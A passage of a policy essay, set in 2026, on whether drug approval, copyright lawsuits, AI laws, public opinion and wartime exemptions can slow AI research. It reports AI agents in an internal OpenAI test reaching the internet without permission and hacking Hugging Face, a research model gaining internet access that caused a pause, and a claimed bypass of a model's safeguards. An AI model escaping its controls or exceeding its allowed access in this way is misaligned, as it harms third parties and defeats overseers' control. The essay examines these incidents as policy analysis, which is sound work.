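The study is good evidence that approval costs stop companies from trying things. AI could strengthen this effect for drugs, because approval will make up more of the total cost if inventing a molecule becomes cheap. But the study covers established devices that the FDA had decided were safe enough for lighter rules. Engineers already knew how those devices failed, which nobody can know about a new molecule until people take it.

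### What the trials catch

The 1962 law followed the thalidomide disaster. Doctors in dozens of countries had given the drug to pregnant women, and it harmed more than 10,000 babies. Few of them were American, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept asking for better safety data instead of approving the drug.

Trials also catch drugs that work as designed and still don't help. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, since people with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. When researchers later ran a large trial, 63 of about 750 patients on two of these drugs died, compared with 26 of a similar number on placebo. A milder case came in September 2026, in the late-stage trial that BioinvestGPT got wrong. Novartis's pelacarsen lowers a particle in the blood linked to heart disease, but it didn't prevent heart attacks or strokes.

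Regulators also analyze companies' results themselves. Replimune reported that 33.6% of patients responded to its melanoma treatment, but the FDA calculated 15.7%, according to BioWorld's *Replimune’s rollercoaster*. The agency had rejected the treatment twice but still approved it in August 2026. That summer, its advisers voted 9–3 against Capricor's muscular dystrophy therapy (BioSpace's *Capricor, Replimune reviews signal FDA’s return to reliability*), and the FDA rejected it in November.

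Prasad and Makary reply, correctly, that repeating a badly designed trial does not make it better. They also calculate that an ineffective drug has a 2.5% chance of passing one trial and about a 0.06% chance of passing two. How much this difference matters depends on how many ineffective drugs companies test.

Suppose companies test 100 drugs and a trial recognises a working drug 90% of the time. If 50 of the drugs work, about 45 good ones and one useless one will pass a single trial. If only ten work, nine good ones and about two useless ones will pass, so a fifth of the successes will be useless. A second trial would reduce that share to less than 1%, but would also reject about one more good drug. Confirmatory evidence would eliminate some of the useless drugs too, though it might not have caught the heart drugs. One trial could therefore be enough if AI makes drug candidates better, but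 it would be risky if AI mainly produces more of them.

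## Can lawsuits stop or slow AI developers?

AI developers can usually train and sell a model without prior approval, so people who object have to go to court afterwards. AI companies have faced about 200 US lawsuits since 2020, according to Down To Earth's *Is all fair and legal in the AI world?* More than half are about copyright, and ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of US Copyright Litigation v. AI companies* (2026) listed 128 of those in July. The suits have cost developers a lot of money and changed some products, but none has yet stopped a leading developer from training or releasing a model.

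### What a court could do

A judge could issue an injunction against training on certain data or selling a model. Even if the company has broken the law, the person suing in an American court normally has to show that money couldn't make up for the harm and that the injunction wouldn't damage the public interest.

A judge could also order a company to destroy a model. US copyright law allows courts to have infringing copies destroyed, and the New York Times asked for this when it sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023. In a similar but smaller case in 2021, the photo app Everalbum settled with the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer regulator, and had to delete face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures.

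Damages can be very large because US law lets many copyright owners claim them without proving a loss. The law normally sets a minimum of $750 per work, and a maximum of $150,000 if the copying was wilful. A developer that copied millions of works could in theory owe more than it is worth.

A lawsuit can ruin a company by scaring off investors before a court rules on it. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that made an AI tool for searching legal cases, closed in January 2021, eight months after the publisher Thomson Reuters sued it for copying its material. ROSS said the suit had left it unable to raise money. The judge didn't rule on whether the copying was legal until four years after ROSS closed.

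### Two California rulings

Fair use is a rule in US copyright law that allows some copying without the owner's permission, for purposes such as criticism, teaching and research. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original.

Two federal judges in San Francisco applied this rule to language models in the same week of June 2025. William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, and so was its scanning of printed books it had bought, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). He didn't excuse the company's pirated copies. Alsup wrote in his *Order on Fair Use* that Anthropic downloaded at least five million books from one pirate library in 2021 and at least two million from another in 2022.

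Two days later Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, mainly because the 13 authors suing it had brought too little evidence. He thought a model could harm authors by flooding the market with competing books, and he wrote in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* that training without permission would probably be illegal "in most cases". But Law360's *Meta Beats 'Half-Hearted' Harm Args In AI Fair Use Suit* quotes him calling the idea that this would stop AI "ridiculous", since companies that expect to earn billions or even trillions of dollars would find a way to pay.

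### Anthropic's $1.5 billion

Alsup ordered a trial over the pirated books and let the authors sue as a group. Anthropic might then have owed as much as $1 trillion, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement*. That is roughly the maximum for seven million books. The eventual settlement covered only about 500,000, for which damages could have ranged from $375 million to $75 billion. Obsolete's *Anthropic Faces Potentially “Business-Ending” Copyright Lawsuit* also notes that judges often cut awards that would bankrupt a large company.

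Even so, Anthropic was in real danger. It had $20.3 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of 2025, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. It would probably have needed a bond for the full award to delay payment during an appeal.

In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, to settle a piracy lawsuit (Fortune, *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books*, 2026). A judge overruled all 53 objections and gave final approval on July 20, 2026 (Pawlak, *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court*, 2026), but objectors have since filed several appeals (Writer Beware, *Anthropic Settlement Update*, 2026). Anthropic has to delete the pirated files but can keep its models.

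The table compares the settlement with figures from Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing. The blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, and the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* both cover the filing.

| Anthropic's finances | Amount | Settlement as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2025 | $4.6 billion | 33% |
| Spending on computing in 2025 | $7.3 billion | 21% |
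| Revenue, January–June 2026 | $16.3 billion | 9% |
| Cash and short-term investments, end of June 2026 | $131.7 billion | 1% |

Anthropic paid $300 million of its $1.5 billion book settlement during 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead*. That was 4% of what it spent on computing that year. By the summer of 2026, it was taking in the full settlement amount about every eight days. A defendant growing this fast benefits from every delay, because the same bill gets easier to pay.

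Investors also kept funding Anthropic. It raised $13 billion around the time of the settlement, then another $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). The lawsuits may have led to worse terms, but they didn't cut off its funding the way Thomson Reuters' suit cut off ROSS's.

### Why losing didn't settle the question for chatbots

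On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit decided the ROSS case, the first ruling on AI training from a federal appeals court. ROSS had used 2,243 short summaries of points of law, written by editors at Thomson Reuters' legal research service Westlaw, without permission. The court ruled that this wasn't fair use. ROSS had built a direct rival to Westlaw, and it could have trained on the judges' opinions themselves, which are free to copy. According to National Law Review's *Headnote to Self*, the court called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case".

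The judges distinguished generative AI in a footnote. ROSS's tool could only find passages in existing opinions, whereas a language model writes new text, so its developer has a better argument that the copying served a new purpose. But National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* notes that the court also counted harm to a growing market in licences for training data. If other courts accept that reasoning, chatbot companies could lose more easily.

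It might also make injunctions less likely. Once publishers regularly sell licences, a developer can argue that money is enough to compensate them.

The most important undecided case is the suit by the New York Times and other publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft. The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). If every work qualified for statutory damages, the total would be about $8 billion at the $750 minimum and about $32 billion at the $3,000 per work that Anthropic agreed to pay. For comparison, OpenAI's valuation in May was $852 billion, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

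The publishers have the kind of evidence that Chhabria found missing in Meta's case. The head of ChatGPT described OpenAI's products as "largely substitutive" for publishers' work, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Microsoft executives’ quotes on AI training threaten copyright defence*. The US Justice Department supports the companies and argued in September that a ruling against them would hurt American competitiveness and national security, Down To Earth reports. The judge, Sidney Stein, doesn't have to agree, and he had not ruled by early November.

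European courts have also disagreed. The photo licensing company Getty Images sued Stability AI in London, but dropped its main claim during the trial because it had no evidence that Stability's image generator was trained in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court ruled that the model wasn't itself an illegal copy, since it didn't store Getty's pictures (Tobitt, 2025, *Publishers versus AI*).

The same month, a Munich court ruled that OpenAI's models did contain copies of the lyrics to nine German songs, which ChatGPT could reproduce almost word for word. It ordered OpenAI to stop storing and reproducing the lyrics and to pay damages. The injunction restricts what a leading model may contain, but only for those nine songs. OpenAI could still appeal, and ChatGPT stayed on sale in Germany.

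### Courts are slower than model releases

| Case | Filed | First ruling on whether the copying was legal | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors v. Anthropic | August 2024 | June 2025 | 10 months |
| Authors v. Meta | July 2023 | June 2025 | 23 months |
| Getty v. Stability AI (UK) | January 2023 | November 2025 | 34 months |
| New York Times v. OpenAI and Microsoft | December 2023 | None by early November 2026 | More than 34 months |
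| Thomson Reuters v. ROSS | May 2020 | February 2025 | 57 months |

The ROSS appeal took another 19 months, and The Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) notes that damages are still undecided.

Anthropic released Opus 4.5, then its most powerful model, in November 2025 and Opus 5.5 in October 2026, with versions 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 5 in between. At that rate of about one release every two months, even the fastest case in the table lasted long enough for four or five releases. An order to destroy the model that prompted a lawsuit would often arrive after its developer had replaced it. An order about training data could have more effect, because developers tend to reuse data from one model to the next.

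A preliminary injunction, like the one the NAACP wants against xAI's turbines, could avoid this problem. Music publishers who sued Anthropic in October 2023 asked for one to keep their lyrics out of its training data. The judge refused in March 2025, 17 months after they sued, partly because they hadn't shown harm that money couldn't repair.

### Suits over harm to users

Families have sued OpenAI, Google and Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play friends or fictional characters, alleging that their products encouraged suicide or worsened delusions. By March 2026, Character.AI had settled at least one of these cases and OpenAI was fighting more than a dozen, according to *Meta’s Big Court Defeat Has Huge Implications for Lawsuits* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, filed three more against OpenAI in October.

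Courts have decided little in these cases, partly because settlements leave the legal questions open. In the main early ruling, in May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother's lawsuit against Character.AI over her son's suicide proceed. The judge declined to hold, at that stage, that free-speech law protects a chatbot's words.

The products have changed, however. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued the company. In November, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with its bots. Regulators and politicians were also pressing both companies, so the lawsuits may not be the only cause. There is no sign that either change slowed research, and a company can restrict what teenagers do with one model while training the next as before.

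Social media cases suggest that these suits could become much more expensive. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman through features such as endless scrolling. In August, a California judge approved an $18 billion settlement between Meta and most US states over the design of its platforms. The settlement equals about a month of Meta's revenue, according to Down To Earth. That is much larger than most copyright settlements, but Meta can still afford it.

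A business that uses another company's AI may be the one that pays for the AI's mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay a passenger about C$800 after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong advice about fares. Mondaq's *AI Litigation Roundup* says that newer US suits increasingly target companies that use AI, not just those that develop it. The risk of being sued could make hospitals and banks slower to adopt AI agents, but it would affect developers' own research only if their sales fell sharply.

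A disaster could produce claims that no developer could pay. Anthropic has warned investors that the whole insurance industry may be too small to cover such a disaster, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Liability is a weak deterrent to disasters that large, because a company can't lose more than it owns, whether the damage comes to $2 trillion or $20 trillion.

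### Paying more or stopping

Nearly all of these suits raise the price of development. If Anthropic had to pay $3,000 for each of the seven million books it downloaded, it would owe $21 billion. That is about seven months of payments under its computing deal with SpaceX, which will cost roughly $3.1 billion a month at full capacity. Anthropic could afford this, but a start-up trying to catch up probably couldn't, so expensive data might reduce the number of leading developers without slowing the ones that remain.

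Record labels have come closer to getting models withdrawn. They sued Suno and Udio, whose AI generates songs, and some have since settled in return for licensing deals. In its November 2025 settlement with Warner Music, Suno said it would retire its existing models once licensed replacements were ready. The settlement changes what Suno can offer, but lets it keep working while it builds the replacements.

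Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI threatened to disrupt a leading developer more directly. He sought the removal of OpenAI's chief executive and president, and a payment of more than $100 billion to its non-profit arm. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. Because the case was decided on timing, it provides little evidence about whether a court would remove the leaders of such a large company.

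An injunction against a leading model would harm its developer much more than any settlement so far. At its summer 2026 sales rate, Anthropic would lose about $5.5 billion from a 30-day halt in sales, more than three times what it agreed to pay the authors, and some customers would switch to a rival for good. A ban on sales alone would still let the company use the model for its own research. To slow that research, a judge would also have to forbid internal use or make the company retrain without the disputed data.

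A ruling by Stein that OpenAI's training was illegal wouldn't by itself stop or slow the company. He would still have to choose a remedy, and OpenAI would ask a higher court to suspend it. An order barring a company from using its current model would have that effect if the appeals court let it start immediately. Congress could then replace the ban with a fee. In March 2026 the White House suggested that Congress consider a system for copyright owners to negotiate payment from AI companies collectively.

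## Do AI laws and public opposition reach the research done inside AI companies?

The main duties in most AI laws start when a company releases a model, but AI systems do much of their research work before then. A court that banned sales of a model could likewise leave its developer free to use it for research. Models can also cause harm before release. In July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents in an internal OpenAI test got onto the internet without permission and hacked another company, Hugging Face, according to Chan and colleagues. OpenAI hadn't released the model involved.

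### What three laws require

The EU AI Act exempts research before release, but it is unclear whether this exemption covers a company that uses an unreleased model every day to write code and run experiments. Kwon and Casper think it probably doesn't, because the Act also applies to systems a company puts into service for its "own use". They also argue that a separate exemption for scientific research wouldn't cover a system that helps develop a commercial product. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, sets out the arguments on both sides and calls the question open.

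Even if Kwon and Casper are right, European regulators would learn little about internal models. A developer must give them a detailed report on a model's abilities only when it puts the model on the market. Before that, regulators mainly get a general description of the company's safety procedures and reports of any serious incidents. A model that an American company used only in its California offices might not fall under the Act at all.

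In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing some of the Act's rules from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and a few to 2028. These rules cover high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. The delay would give employers and banks more time but would make little difference to AI research, because the duties of companies that develop general-purpose models already started in August 2025.

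California's SB 53 deals with internal use more directly. Since January 2026, companies that develop the largest models and have revenue above $500 million have had to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including those from using their own models internally. They must also send the state a summary of those internal risks every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" they choose, according to Mayer Brown (2025). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has nearly the same requirements but gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California.

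| Law | In force | Does it cover internal use? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Since August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | Disputed | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Yes, through risk summaries and incident reports | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Yes, in much the same way | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

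The American fines are trivial for a leading developer, since Anthropic took in $1 million about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026. The maximum European fine, based on Anthropic's 2025 revenue, would be about $138 million, which is more serious but still less than a tenth of what the company paid the authors.

The state laws also give officials little basis for action. Both require a developer to review its risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. Kwon and Casper add that no independent body checks the summaries. Models also change quickly between reports. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of tasks that AI can handle grows by almost 80% in three months.

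SB 53 could, however, stop a company from using a model if the company had promised to stop in its own safety plan. A developer that breaks its plan can be fined, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). But the developer writes the plan and can change it, provided it publishes the new version within 30 days.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier, stronger bill in 2024 that would have made developers liable for some disasters. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state lawmakers then concentrated more on transparency and less on liability. While negotiating SB 53, they cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and made the summaries of internal risks confidential, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

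There is no public sign that any of these laws has delayed the training or internal use of a model. Meta withheld a model from Europe in 2024 and blamed unpredictable regulation, but the decision did not restrict its own researchers' use of the model.

### An order that did reach inside

The US government stopped a leading model in June 2026 without using an AI law. Days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models (Kahn, 2026). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers.

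The government worried that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the flaw was minor and that models already on sale could find the same software vulnerabilities. The Commerce Department lifted the export controls on June 30, after 18 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his staff had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*).

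On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and had to wait until July 8 for permission to release it widely. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, describes this as prior approval in all but name. Trump's executive order of June 2 had stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing.

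So fear of a security threat created a barrier. It didn't last long, and critics complained that it gave Chinese developers time to catch up, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). It also affected sales much more than research. Anthropic's foreign researchers lost access to its best models, but the order didn't bar its American researchers from using them.

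### The attempt to override state laws

For most of the previous year, the White House had been trying to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year halt on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. Republican leaders failed to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill that autumn. In December President Trump signed an order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband grants from some states.

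A president can't override a state law by executive order. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling that the state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. Nearly a year later, SB 53 is still in force, and New York's law is still due to start in January. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam in *United States*.

Support in Congress for preemption of state AI laws has shrunk with each attempt. A draft from June 2026 would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, criticised it. In July the draft's sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, turned its safety provisions into the FRONTIER Act, which would have blocked only new state rules on audits,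 incident reports and risk disclosure. In November Trahan proposed keeping any state law stricter than the federal one (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026)).

Part of the reason is that the White House changed its mind about the danger. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the shift to April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its first Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking.

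### What Congress could do, and when

For now, the main federal policy is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. (The administration calls all AI "super intelligence".) A White House task force has given leading developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to do so and that minimum standards for their internal controls were due by January 31, 2027. A company could miss either deadline without breaking the law, but after the June order it might hesitate to annoy the same officials.

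Three bills would go further, and all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*, written for Transformer, a newsletter that favours stronger AI regulation.

| Bill | Main requirements | Effect on research before release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Audits and incident reports, with no binding federal safety standards | Small, unless the government used its power to block a model |
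| MONITOR Act | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model | Mostly indirect, since a company could keep using a model while it waited |
| SAFE AI Act | Government tests before internal use, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Potentially large |

Only the SAFE AI Act deals directly with the speed of AI research. Its regulator could require companies to keep a specified amount of human oversight. Hashim says this power would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated AI research. Such a rule would be like reserving tasks for humans in Erdil and Besiroglu's model, where a small human share is a minor constraint at first but a major one once AI labour is plentiful.

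But most of the SAFE AI Act wouldn't take effect until 18 months after it passed. At METR's doubling time, the longest tasks AI can handle would grow in that time from 27 hours to about 860, or five months of full-time work. Chan and colleagues calculate, from estimates based on limited data, that AI progress could become ten times faster within about 18 months of full automation. If full automation arrived on the day the bill passed, that speedup could come before most of the bill's limits took effect. Its emergency powers, however, would be available almost at once. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes them as powers to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

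Politicians have proposed other powers that would largely not apply to research. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown and fine a company up to $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency order. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. However, the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have covered that breach.

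At the other extreme, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would make companies suspend work on advanced AI until regulators had set safety rules, and would ban them from ever building superintelligence. Executives who broke the law could go to prison for decades, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Sanders plans to bring the bill back in January.

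Any of these bills would need Republican votes. From January the Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). A bill normally needs 60 votes to pass the Senate, and overriding a veto by Trump would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. The three bills have one Republican sponsor in total, who is backing the SAFE AI Act.

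The companies don't all want the strongest version either. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, even though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown a month earlier. Amodei published a tougher proposal on November 30.

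### Measuring automated research

Before governments can limit automated AI research, they need to know how much of it there is. In September 2026 Chan and colleagues, who include scientists at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, proposed that governments consider making companies report it in a standard way. The reports could cover:

- the share of research contributions that come from AI systems
- how fast algorithms are getting more efficient
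- how spending divides between human researchers, computing for experiments, and computing for AI researchers
- how the company decides to give AI systems a bigger role, and who supervises them

The spending figures would help resolve a disagreement about whether AI research can keep accelerating by itself. The answer depends partly on whether better AI researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, and outsiders have little data on this. Chan and colleagues also suggest that auditors could work inside the companies, as inspectors do at nuclear power plants, and that governments could prepare ways to pause particular research jobs in data centres. They warn that a government could abuse such powers by slowing every company except a favoured one.

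Reporting alone would hardly slow research. But a regulator that couldn't measure the growth of AI's capabilities couldn't enforce a limit on it.

A House Democrat and a House Republican have introduced a narrower version of the idea. According to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, federal evaluators could ask companies how much AI development takes place without human review. This power would apply to the companies' testing agreements with the government, so a company without one might not be covered.

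Amodei's November proposal includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. At today's pace this would be a modest restriction, because researchers could keep using the previous model. With a 90-day wait and METR's doubling time for task length, that model could handle tasks a little over half as long as the new one could. The rule would matter far more if AI began producing better AI every few weeks, because a 90-day wait would allow at most four generations a year, each used to build the next. But outsiders would not easily notice a violation, so the rule would also need auditors or reliable whistleblowers.

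### Does public support turn into law?

Most Americans tell pollsters they want more AI regulation. In a 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans (Hendrix 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). That question didn't mention any drawback to regulation. In a 2025 Gallup survey that did, 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. But people who don't expect to gain much from AI may not mind slower development, and Gallup didn't ask whether respondents would accept a delay to a specific benefit, such as a cure for cancer.

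Voters may now care about AI more than those surveys suggest. In an NBC exit poll in November 2026, more than half said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, according to Lau and colleagues. But the result combines the two subjects, so it may partly reflect anger about electricity bills, and a voter who wants to stop a local data centre doesn't necessarily want inspectors inside companies like OpenAI.

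Both sides have spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a campaign group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger rules. Money didn't prevent the industry from losing the November votes on data centres, but it may be more useful in Congress, where lobbyists can argue over definitions and deadlines that few voters read about.

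So far, public support has produced very little federal law. By mid-September 2026, 11 AI bills had cleared a House committee, but none had received a full House vote (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Most of them came from a draft by Obernolte, who called the process "frustratingly slow". Democrats may not move much faster. Their House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, left open the possibility of a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their own powers.

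The difficulty of passing federal laws has helped save state AI laws from preemption, but it has also protected AI companies from federal limits. Voters have had more effect where they could decide a question themselves, as they could with data centres but not with what happens on a company's computers. If the slowdown many voters want reaches AI research soon, it will probably be through a shortage of data centres to run experiments in.

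A disaster might change this. Although the Hugging Face breach harmed few people directly, it prompted several bills within weeks, none of which has become law yet.

### Workers who might resist

Unions have mostly fought over jobs outside the laboratories. Labour groups supported SB 53 and opposed federal preemption. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed requiring AI companies to have a federal charter, with a union representative on each board and a duty to bargain with workers (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026)). The proposal could give staff some influence over how fast a company automates its research, but Jayapal hasn't introduced it as a bill.

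Licensed professions have had more success protecting their own work. In August 2025 Illinois banned AI systems from providing therapy, but let licensed therapists use them for administrative tasks. A law like this could deprive medical researchers of some data on how patients respond to AI treatment, but it doesn't restrict anyone training a model.

The people who do AI research are the best placed to slow it. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but the companies kept working. Employees who object more strongly risk their jobs. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October, one of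 whom blamed the decision on their concern for safety. Employees will also lose bargaining power as AI takes over more of their work, because a strike would stop less of the research.

### OpenAI's eleven-day pause

OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that it can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A leading developer can therefore stop its most advanced work for days without collapsing, and an official who wanted to stop that work would face few technical obstacles.

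The pause is weak evidence about what would happen if a government imposed one. OpenAI decided when to stop, which work to pause and when to start again. It also had its own reasons to fix the problem, since a model that escapes its controls could damage the company or leak its secrets. At METR's doubling time, the length of tasks AI can handle grows by about 7% in 11 days, which a rival could hardly turn into a lasting lead. Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, but that was voluntary too.

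An imposed pause would often come when the company believed its models were safe, and would continue until officials were satisfied. The company might sue, or argue that its work didn't count as training. If its competitors were exempt, it would have more reason to resist. The June export order is a better guide, because Anthropic thought the government was wrong and still switched off both models within hours. But it lost less than three weeks of sales of two products. Its other models stayed on the market, and most of its research could continue.

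## Do legal limits hold in war, or when the armed forces want the technology?

Armed forces often avoid legal limits by using exemptions that lawmakers wrote in advance. Most of these exemptions cover only the forces' own projects, and some slow civilian work. Civilian companies benefit mainly when a government decides that their product is a matter of security, as Germany did with imported gas in 2022. Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department is different because the limits at issue were mostly in a contract.

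### Powers to set rules aside

| Power | What it permits | What a court can still review |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act exemption | The president can excuse a federal agency's own source of pollution from many requirements, for a year at a time | Whether the president stayed within the Act, probably with a lot of deference |
| Emergency orders under the Federal Power Act | The Energy Department can make a power plant run even if that breaks an environmental rule, for up to 90 days at a time | Whether the facts and the Act justify the order |
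| Defense Production Act | The president can make companies put defence orders first and can ration scarce materials | Whether an order exceeds the Act or the Constitution, though the Act removes the usual right to sue over agency decisions |
| Secrecy orders | The government can stop an inventor from publishing or patenting an invention, usually for a year at a time | Mainly how much compensation the inventor should get |
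| Government use of patents and copyright | A contractor can use protected work if the government authorises it | How much the government owes the owner, who can't get an injunction |
| National-security exclusion in the EU AI Act | Developers can ignore the Act for AI used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes | Whether the use really is exclusive |

The Clean Air Act exemption wouldn't help xAI, because a private company owns its turbines. It could cover generators at a data centre that the Air Force owned and ran. The emergency power over electricity does apply to private companies. In May 2025 the Energy Department ordered a coal plant in Michigan to keep running, eight days before its owner planned to close it, and has since renewed the order.

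Under the copyright rule, if a judge barred an AI company from training on certain books, the government could authorise the copying for a defence contract. The authors could then claim money but not stop the copying. The authorisation probably wouldn't protect a model the company also sold to the public.

Courts sometimes rule against a president even in wartime. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court held 6–3 in June that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power.

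More often, judges defer to the armed forces on how much a rule would harm them. In January 2008 environmental groups won six restrictions on the Navy's sonar training off California, because sonar can injure whales. President Bush exempted the training from one law, and White House officials approved a substitute for the review required by another. The Supreme Court then lifted the two restrictions that the Navy challenged there.

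### American research from 1940 to 1945

The United States began organising scientists for war in June 1940, 18 months before it joined the fighting. The Office of Scientific Research and Development, created a year later, signed more than 2,000 research contracts with universities and companies. After the attack on Pearl Harbor, Congress let agencies sign contracts without competitive bidding if this would help the war effort. It still banned contracts that paid a percentage of what the contractor spent, because they reward waste.

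Patents didn't hold up war production either. Since 1918, patent owners had been able to claim payment from the government but not to stop its contractors from using their inventions. Most research contracts let the contractor keep any new patents and gave the government a free licence. For atomic research, the government usually took control of the patents.

The seizure of land was the harshest case. In late 1942 the Army took about 59,000 acres in Tennessee for uranium plants and moved out roughly 1,000 families, some with only a few weeks' notice. A law passed in March 1942 let the government occupy land as soon as it filed a court petition. Owners could still contest the price, and some at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, won higher payments. The first Hanford reactor started up in September 1944, about a year after construction began, while Vogtle 3, a commercial power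 reactor in Georgia, took ten years. Vogtle 3 was much larger and had to meet safety rules that didn't exist in 1944. Cleaning up Hanford will probably cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

The war also created barriers. The government put secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications, and the economist Daniel Gross later found that this reduced and delayed follow-on inventions. In February 1942 the government stopped the production of civilian cars, and in April it banned most non-essential construction. These restrictions made it much harder to build a new factory for consumer goods in 1943 than in 1939.

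### Germany's gas terminals

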